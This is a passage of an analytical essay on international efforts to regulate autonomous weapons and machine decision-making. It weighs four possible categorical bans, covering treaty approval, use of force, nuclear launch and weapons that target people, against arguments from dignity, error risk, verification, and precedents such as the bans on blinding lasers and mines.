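Support for a treaty had grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later more than 70 states were ready to do so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The count of 98 is not directly comparable with the others, because being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than wanting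 to start from a particular text.

Jurist reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. It had told the September preparatory meeting that the weapons could have big humanitarian advantages and that each state should decide what form human control takes. Britain and China had both asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept, but neither said it had to lead to a treaty.

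Because of the consensus rule, the 98 could not outvote the opponents. The conference instead gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft the provisions of an international instrument and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which required only "elements" of an instrument, and further than Russia's request in September that the group remain a forum for discussion. But Austria warned that same month that another round of deliberation would solve nothing, and the parties have yet to make the decision that divides them most.

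Governments will know the content before they choose the form, and those that fear a treaty may negotiate more seriously if they have not yet agreed to one. But not knowing the form could also weaken the text, because a delegation that expects a binding protocol may resist a strict clause that it would accept in a voluntary framework. In 2028 the United States or Russia could still prevent consensus, and even if the parties adopted a protocol, it would bind only the states that then consented to it.

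### Decisions outside these texts

The CCW talks concern weapons in armed conflict, so they don't directly address whether a machine may start a war. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution of 1 December 2025, comes slightly closer by affirming that the UN Charter, as well as humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. An illegal attack therefore doesn't become legal because a machine carried it out, but the resolution doesn't reserve the decision to attack to a person. Apart from the broad and unexplained understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi, only the nuclear pledges address the decision to begin using force, and they cover only nuclear weapons.

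None of these texts deals with making treaties. The nuclear pledges cover launch decisions, the American directive covers weapons, and the CCW covers conventional weapons, so its experts had no reason to discuss who may sign a trade agreement. Nothing in these documents would stop two governments from letting their AI agents settle tariffs overnight. The governments would have to look to the Vienna Convention and their own constitutions for the relevant rules.

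## The case for and against categorical prohibitions

Governments that want to reserve treaty-making or the use of force to people will need to write new rules. At least four different bans are possible, though campaigners often speak of "a ban", and a good argument for one may not support another. All four would apply no matter how accurate the system was.

### Four bans and four hard cases

Each ban fits into a sentence.

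1. No state may accept a treaty unless a person with authority to represent it has approved the final text.
2. No state may use armed force against another unless a person has decided to do so in the particular case.
3. No state may launch a nuclear weapon unless a person orders the launch after the event that prompts it.
4. No state may use an autonomous weapon that people trigger by being there, or whose target profile represents people.

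The fourth is a shorter version of a clause the ICRC proposed in August 2026. The ICRC's text also covers developing such weapons, and its phrase "presence, proximity or contact" comes from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines.

The treaty prohibition causes a problem when an amendment binds every state that doesn't object. Suppose a country had no delegate at the meeting that adopted new rules on fire detectors for ferries, and nobody at home read the notice. Because no person with authority approved the text, the prohibition would release that country from a useful safety rule. An exception for procedures that people approved in an earlier treaty would solve this, but two governments could then approve a procedure that lets their AI agents set every tariff overnight, which the prohibition was meant to stop.

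A ban on AI systems deciding to use force needs an exception for destroying incoming weapons. If a country fired a missile at a passing warship while the two states were at peace, the ship's automatic gun might shoot the missile down before anyone could react. This is arguably a use of force against the country that fired, so a strict reading of the ban would require the crew to let the missile hit them. With the exception, a cyber defence system could block an intrusion but couldn't disable the foreign computers behind it, which is close to the division that Deeks and colleagues proposed.

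The nuclear rule is hardest to accept when an attack might kill everyone who could give the order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation in the 1980s. As former officials later described it, leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and its sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions. If the system also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the power to launch to a few officers in a bunker. That design complies with the rule if the officers were free to refuse, but a version without them would not. If the rule did not include the word "after", a leader who switched on a fully automatic system could say that she had ordered the launch in advance.

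Under the rule on attacking people, a munition that targets tanks may kill a crew of four, because its target profile represents a tank, but it may not attack a soldier walking beside the tank. The rule is harder to apply to a soldier on a motorcycle. Software that detects motorcycles is arguably targeting an object, although the only reason to attack a motorcycle would be to kill its rider.

### Dignity

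Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued from human dignity in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Even if autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law and would save lives on average, he wrote, it might be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, and if it is wrong, no degree of competence can justify it. He believed that a human being should have to make that decision and take responsibility for each life lost. Machines, he wrote, "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have such power over people.

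Heyns was more cautious than some of those who cite him. He thought a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, and he asked for national moratoria until states agreed on a framework, not for a permanent ban. He also pointed out that the Hague rules of 1907 require combatants "to be commanded by a person". This is weak support for a prohibition, because the phrase comes from a list of conditions that militias must meet to count as lawful fighters, and an officer who sends out a swarm of drones still meets that condition.

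In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) goes further and argues that the duty already exists. The law allows a state to override someone's right to life only under limited conditions, and deciding whether those conditions are met takes interpretation. Asaro compares this with a court, where due process gives people the right to question how a rule applies to them and to appeal to human understanding. He concludes that nobody may delegate to a machine the power to start using lethal force, and that a person must consider "each and every" use of it. He treats whether a machine could perform well enough as a separate, empirical question.

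One objection to the dignity argument is that the victims die whether a person or a machine chose them. War also kills many people whom nobody considered individually, such as soldiers in a trench shelled by artillery. If dignity requires somebody to consider each victim, it rules out such shelling too. But if a person only has to decide on the attack, a commander who launches an autonomous munition may have met that requirement.

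Defenders can reply that the artillery crew at least chose that trench, whereas the munition sorts people by their shape or heat. Human Rights Watch objects that such algorithms "reduce people to data points". That is a difference, but a sniper ordered to shoot any man carrying a rifle is also applying a pattern. A more promising reply concerns the people who use the weapons. According to *Crimes of dispassion*, autonomous weapons dehumanise those who carry out the violence as well as their victims, and turn killing into an authorised routine that weakens moral restraint. Researchers could look for evidence of this effect, which they could not do for a claim that a process is inherently wrong.

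Dignity is a stronger argument in policing than in war, because police officers may not kill someone merely for belonging to the other side. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns, writing about law enforcement, as calling force by unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity". In war, the argument remains contested both among people who dislike these weapons and among those who favour them. Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) lists philosophers on both sides of the argument.

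Even if the dignity argument succeeds, it doesn't quite match the scope of the fourth ban. The ICRC (2021) accepted that its ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, and called them "most acute" when the weapon targets people directly. But the four soldiers in the tank die by the same process that would have killed the soldier beside it. Someone who relies on dignity alone should probably want a wider ban than the ICRC does. The dignity argument doesn't support a ban on machine-made fisheries treaties.

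### Humanity and public conscience

Supporters of a ban on killing by machine cite the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference. In its modern form, the clause provides that where treaties don't cover a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Supporters argue that killing by machine offends both humanity and public conscience, so it may be unlawful even if no treaty specifically bans it.

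Supporters could point to open letters from 2015 and 2017 that called for prohibitions and regulation as evidence of public conscience. The ICRC cited these letters as examples of ethical concern among leading figures in science and the technology industry. The signatories included 4,502 AI and robotics researchers, 26,215 other people and the heads of 100 technology companies. These numbers show that many informed people are worried, but they don't measure what the public would think if the alternative were a weapon that killed more civilians, or how many people declined to sign.

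The Martens Clause is also a difficult legal basis for a ban on autonomous weapons, because it fills gaps in the law, and the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution already govern attacks by these weapons. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with new military technology but found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in existing law. If the clause did not establish a ban on weapons that can destroy a city, it is unlikely to establish one on autonomous drones. It works better as a reason for states to write a new rule, and diplomats have used it that way.

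### Errors that nobody can undo

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket exhaust.

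Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to treat a Soviet missile warning as a false alarm does not quite prove that humans judge better than machines, though people often cite it as proof. Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack. A programmer could also have made the warning system wait for radar confirmation. Humans also mistake harmless objects for threats, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

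The better argument from the Petrov case is that an officer can prevent mistaken launches even if he is a worse judge than the machine, as long as he sometimes catches its errors. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every 50 years, and the officer on duty believes one false alarm in ten. An automatic system would launch by mistake about once in 50 years, while one that also needs the officer's order would do so about once in 500 years. The officer needs some independent basis for doubt, because he won't catch any errors if he always believes his screen.

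The drawback of this second check is that he may also refuse to believe in a real attack. A country with nuclear submarines at sea would lose fairly little from that mistake, since the submarines could still retaliate hours later, but a ship with a missile ten seconds away would be destroyed. This is why requiring a human decision is reasonable for a nuclear launch but not for every shot from a ship's gun.

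In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated system for nuclear response, arguing that faster missiles were leaving a president too little time to decide. This argument is the strongest objection to the nuclear ban. It applies most to a country whose few nuclear weapons are all on land, within minutes' reach of an enemy's missiles. But such a country could protect its weapons by moving or hiding them, which would give its leaders more time without the risk of an automated system starting a nuclear war because of a sensor error.

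Speed is a bigger problem for the ban on machines deciding to go to war. Heyns recognised that humans have in some respects become the slowest part of a modern military, and an army that waits for a minister while its radars are being destroyed may lose them all. An exception for interception answers much of this objection, but it doesn't help a country that runs out of interceptors. That country would need a person to authorise a strike on the launchers very quickly. Speed also makes machine decisions dangerous, and Asaro compares the danger with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading pushed the Dow Jones index down by about 1,000 points, or 9%. Most of the loss disappeared within the hour, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, which nobody could do with a missile strike.

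The need for speed is a weak objection to a ban on machines targeting people. Soldiers on foot move slowly enough for an operator to respond, and nearly all attacks that are too fast for an operator come from missiles, shells or drones, which the ban would let a machine shoot at. Jamming is a more serious problem, because an operator who has lost the link to the weapon can't respond at all.

### Machines and frightened soldiers

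Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has proposed giving military robots an "ethical governor". As Asaro describes it, programmers would translate humanitarian law and the rules of engagement into constraints, and the governor would block any action that broke them. Arkin adds that a robot can sacrifice itself where nobody would expect a soldier to, so it might comply with the law better than people do. Heyns cites Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, for the view that such weapons, within proper limits, could make war more humane and save lives on all sides.

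Heyns himself conceded much of this. He wrote that robots don't act out of revenge or panic and do not rape. A soldier who meets an unknown figure in a doorway may shoot at once to save his own life, while a robot can move closer and fire only if somebody fires at it. If such robots reliably killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths, and some writers argue that armies might even have a duty to use them.

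Allowing a robot to shoot only after it has been shot at would not protect every civilian. Under ICRC guidance, which Asaro discusses, a civilian must meet three conditions to count as taking a direct part in the fighting and become a lawful target. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend it to support one side against the other. A farmer who fires at soldiers to defend his family from a criminal attack does not meet the third condition, but a robot that returned fire would kill him. A human soldier might also kill him, but could at least understand why he was shooting.

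The ICRC objects to comparing humans with machines. It would instead compare people who choose their targets with people who use a weapon that chooses for them, and it holds that the second group will find it harder to predict and limit the effects. This comparison is fair because people are responsible in both cases. But the ICRC's conclusion is a prediction about results, and it could be wrong for a particular weapon in a particular place.

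Defenders of a ban have a better answer, which is to let the governor block attacks but not start them. An army could fit the same software to a remotely operated weapon, where it would block an unlawful shot that a frightened or vengeful operator tried to take. The operator would also have less reason to panic, being far from the fighting. This would secure much of the benefit Arkin hopes for. Asaro wants research money to go into helping people make better decisions in this way, and warns against judging machines by comparison with a soldier under extreme stress.

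Remotely operated weapons cannot always replace autonomous ones, because they are useless once an enemy jams their link, and the alternative may then be artillery. Anyone who supports a categorical ban therefore has to accept that it may sometimes lead to more civilian deaths, or argue that it prevents more deaths elsewhere. That argument depends on how armies would use an exception to the ban.

### Clear rules and easy exceptions

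A sign that bars lorries over 7.5 tonnes from a bridge is a rule, while one that bars any vehicle too heavy for the bridge is a standard. The rule will stop some lorries that could have crossed safely, but drivers know what to do and police can check. The standard gets every case right if everyone judges well, but drivers in a hurry may not. Similarly, a ban on targeting people is a rule, while the "context-appropriate human judgement and control" that diplomats have discussed in Geneva is a standard, and an army that judges its own compliance with a standard will seldom conclude that it has breached it.

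Exceptions can also grow. Heyns notes that armies first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and that governments tend to drop such limits once a technology gives them an advantage. Asaro similarly sees a ban as protection against a series of small steps that each look harmless. If a treaty let autonomous weapons target people only in "areas without civilians", a general who wanted to use them in a half-empty town would have a strong reason to believe that the civilians had left.

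But outsiders may not be able to verify compliance with a clear rule. Heyns wrote that "bright lines are difficult to find" in robotics, because the technology develops gradually and combines parts that have many civilian uses. The ICRC notes that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one may take only a software upgrade, or even a change of doctrine. Heyns described South Korean border guard robots that had human operators but also an automatic mode, so an inspector could not tell from examining one how it would later operate.

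The wreck of a drone rarely shows whether a person chose its target either. Heyns suggested installing recording devices and requiring a review of the footage after every lethal use, which would help if the army kept honest records and let others see them. Outsiders might also notice a pattern. If an army's drones kept hitting individual soldiers where no radio signal could get through, its claim that operators had chosen them would be hard to believe. Evidence like this could expose large violations but probably not small ones.

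The treaty ban is the easiest of the four to verify, because each government can ask the other for a letter signed by a minister. The signature shows who took responsibility for the text, though it doesn't prove that the minister read it.

### The ICRC's two bans

The ICRC proposes two prohibitions and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The first covers weapons whose effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC regards using such a weapon as close to "blind firing", which the ban on indiscriminate weapons already rules out. It considers weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, likely examples. A treaty would make clear which weapons fall under the existing rule.

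The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons is less a categorical prohibition than a useful standard for reliability. It requires users to predict the effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", so armies would still argue about how much certainty is reasonable. A critic could add that nobody can fully explain a human soldier's decisions. The ICRC can reply that an army knows roughly what a trained soldier will do in a strange situation, while image-recognition software may fail in ways its designers never imagined. But if testing made such software as predictable as a soldier, the ban would no longer apply to it.

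The second ban, on weapons that target people, would apply no matter how reliable the weapons became. The ICRC gives legal as well as ethical reasons for it, mainly that people can surrender or be wounded between a weapon's launch and its strike. It also argued in 2021 that a ban would require armies to give up very little, because it knew of no autonomous weapons then in use against people apart from mines.

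The ICRC answers the puzzle about the tank and the soldier by pointing out that states have often protected people more strictly than objects. They prohibited bullets that explode inside the body but kept explosive shells for use against vehicles, and they banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle ones. These examples show that armies can accept such a distinction. They don't fully justify applying it to autonomous weapons, because exploding bullets were banned for the suffering they cause, and a bullet from an autonomous gun causes no more suffering than one from a rifle. Mines are a closer comparison, because they were banned for going off no matter who stepped on them.

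### Lasers and mines

States have banned several categories of weapon because of what they do to people. Two useful comparisons are the 1995 ban on lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which many states adopted.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons that target people |
|---|---|---|---|
| In military use when states agreed the ban? | No | Yes, in many wars | No ban yet, and armies are close to having them |
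| What armies could keep | Range-finders and lasers for use against equipment | Anti-vehicle mines, and mines that a soldier sets off by command | Autonomous weapons for use against objects |
| Forum | The CCW, by consensus | A separate process for willing states | The CCW so far |
| Position of the United States and Russia | Both joined | Both stayed outside | Both oppose a binding treaty |
| Evidence of a breach | Eye injuries | Mines in the ground | Mostly software and records |

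The laser ban was possible because it came early and required states to give up little. A Chinese company was already advertising a blinding laser in 1995, but no army depended on one, and armies had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. The narrow definition also reassured generals because it did not cover the lasers they used for aiming. The ICRC counts the ban among the most successful disarmament agreements and says full compliance was possible because nobody had fielded the weapon.

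Mines, by contrast, had already killed and maimed civilians in dozens of countries, and the injuries were visible in hospitals. When the consensus talks produced only restrictions in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside those talks. They could do so because many armies had concluded that they could manage without these mines. The ICRC credits the treaty with a vast decrease in victims, but adds that major powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their rivals do.

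The mine ban also influenced at least one country that never joined it, the United States, whose forces used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2024 the United States decided to send some to Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. A categorical ban seems to last as long as the states that joined it think they can defend themselves without the weapon.

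That is a bad sign for a ban on autonomous weapons, which armies value far more than blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons work even when an enemy jams communications, and one person can launch many of them. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva talks, warned in March 2026 that states could be "too late" if they waited, and that some might pursue a breakaway treaty. The November conference put off the choice between a binding and a voluntary text. Stop Killer Robots complained that this delays a ban on weapons that target people, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

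A breakaway treaty would probably not include the United States and Russia, so its members might face weapons they had given up. The ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects makes this risk less serious. A member could still use autonomous weapons against an invader's drones, missiles and tanks, and would give up only those that target foot soldiers. A country with a dangerous neighbour would give up much more under a ban on all autonomous weapons.

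### Which ban has the best case

The ban on machine-made treaties is easy to comply with but would prevent the least harm. A bad tariff costs money, and a state can usually renegotiate or leave the treaty. States could get most of the ban's benefit by requiring a named official to confirm each new text, except for technical amendments, without settling whether machines can exercise judgment.

The ban on targeting people has a draft text, a close precedent and an international campaign behind it, but it also rests on the most disputed premises. A supporter must accept the argument from dignity, or believe that the harm from armies abusing exceptions would outweigh any lives that accurate machines might save. The second belief is reasonable given how these weapons perform in towns and how hard it is to check their use. But it is a prediction that better evidence could change, so it supports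 a treaty with regular reviews better than a permanent rule.

A ban on machines deciding to go to war would address a graver danger, but states have done almost no work on it. A blanket ban would be too broad, but a narrower rule might forbid automated strikes on the territory of any state with which the attacker isn't already in an armed conflict, while allowing machines to intercept incoming attacks. This rule would still be difficult to apply to cyber operations, because it can be hard to tell where an intrusion comes from or when blocking it becomes a counterattack.

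The nuclear ban is the best supported of the four and rests on the fewest disputed premises. Its supporters need to accept that warning systems sometimes fail, that nobody can reverse a nuclear launch, and that a state can safely wait for a person to decide. Only the last is seriously disputed, mainly for countries with small and exposed arsenals. The argument does not depend on claims about dignity or about what machines can understand. The United States, Britain, France and China have all endorsed some form of human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

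A ban on automated launch also depends less on inspection. Nobody can examine another country's launch software, but a government that keeps a person in charge of its own missiles protects itself from starting a war by accident, whatever its rivals do. A government would be tempted to cheat mainly if it feared a surprise attack that would kill its leaders. Automatic retaliation can deter such an attack only if the enemy knows about it, so a rational government would have to reveal its own breach. Governments don't always act rationally, though, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter, its system for retaliating after such an attack, secret.
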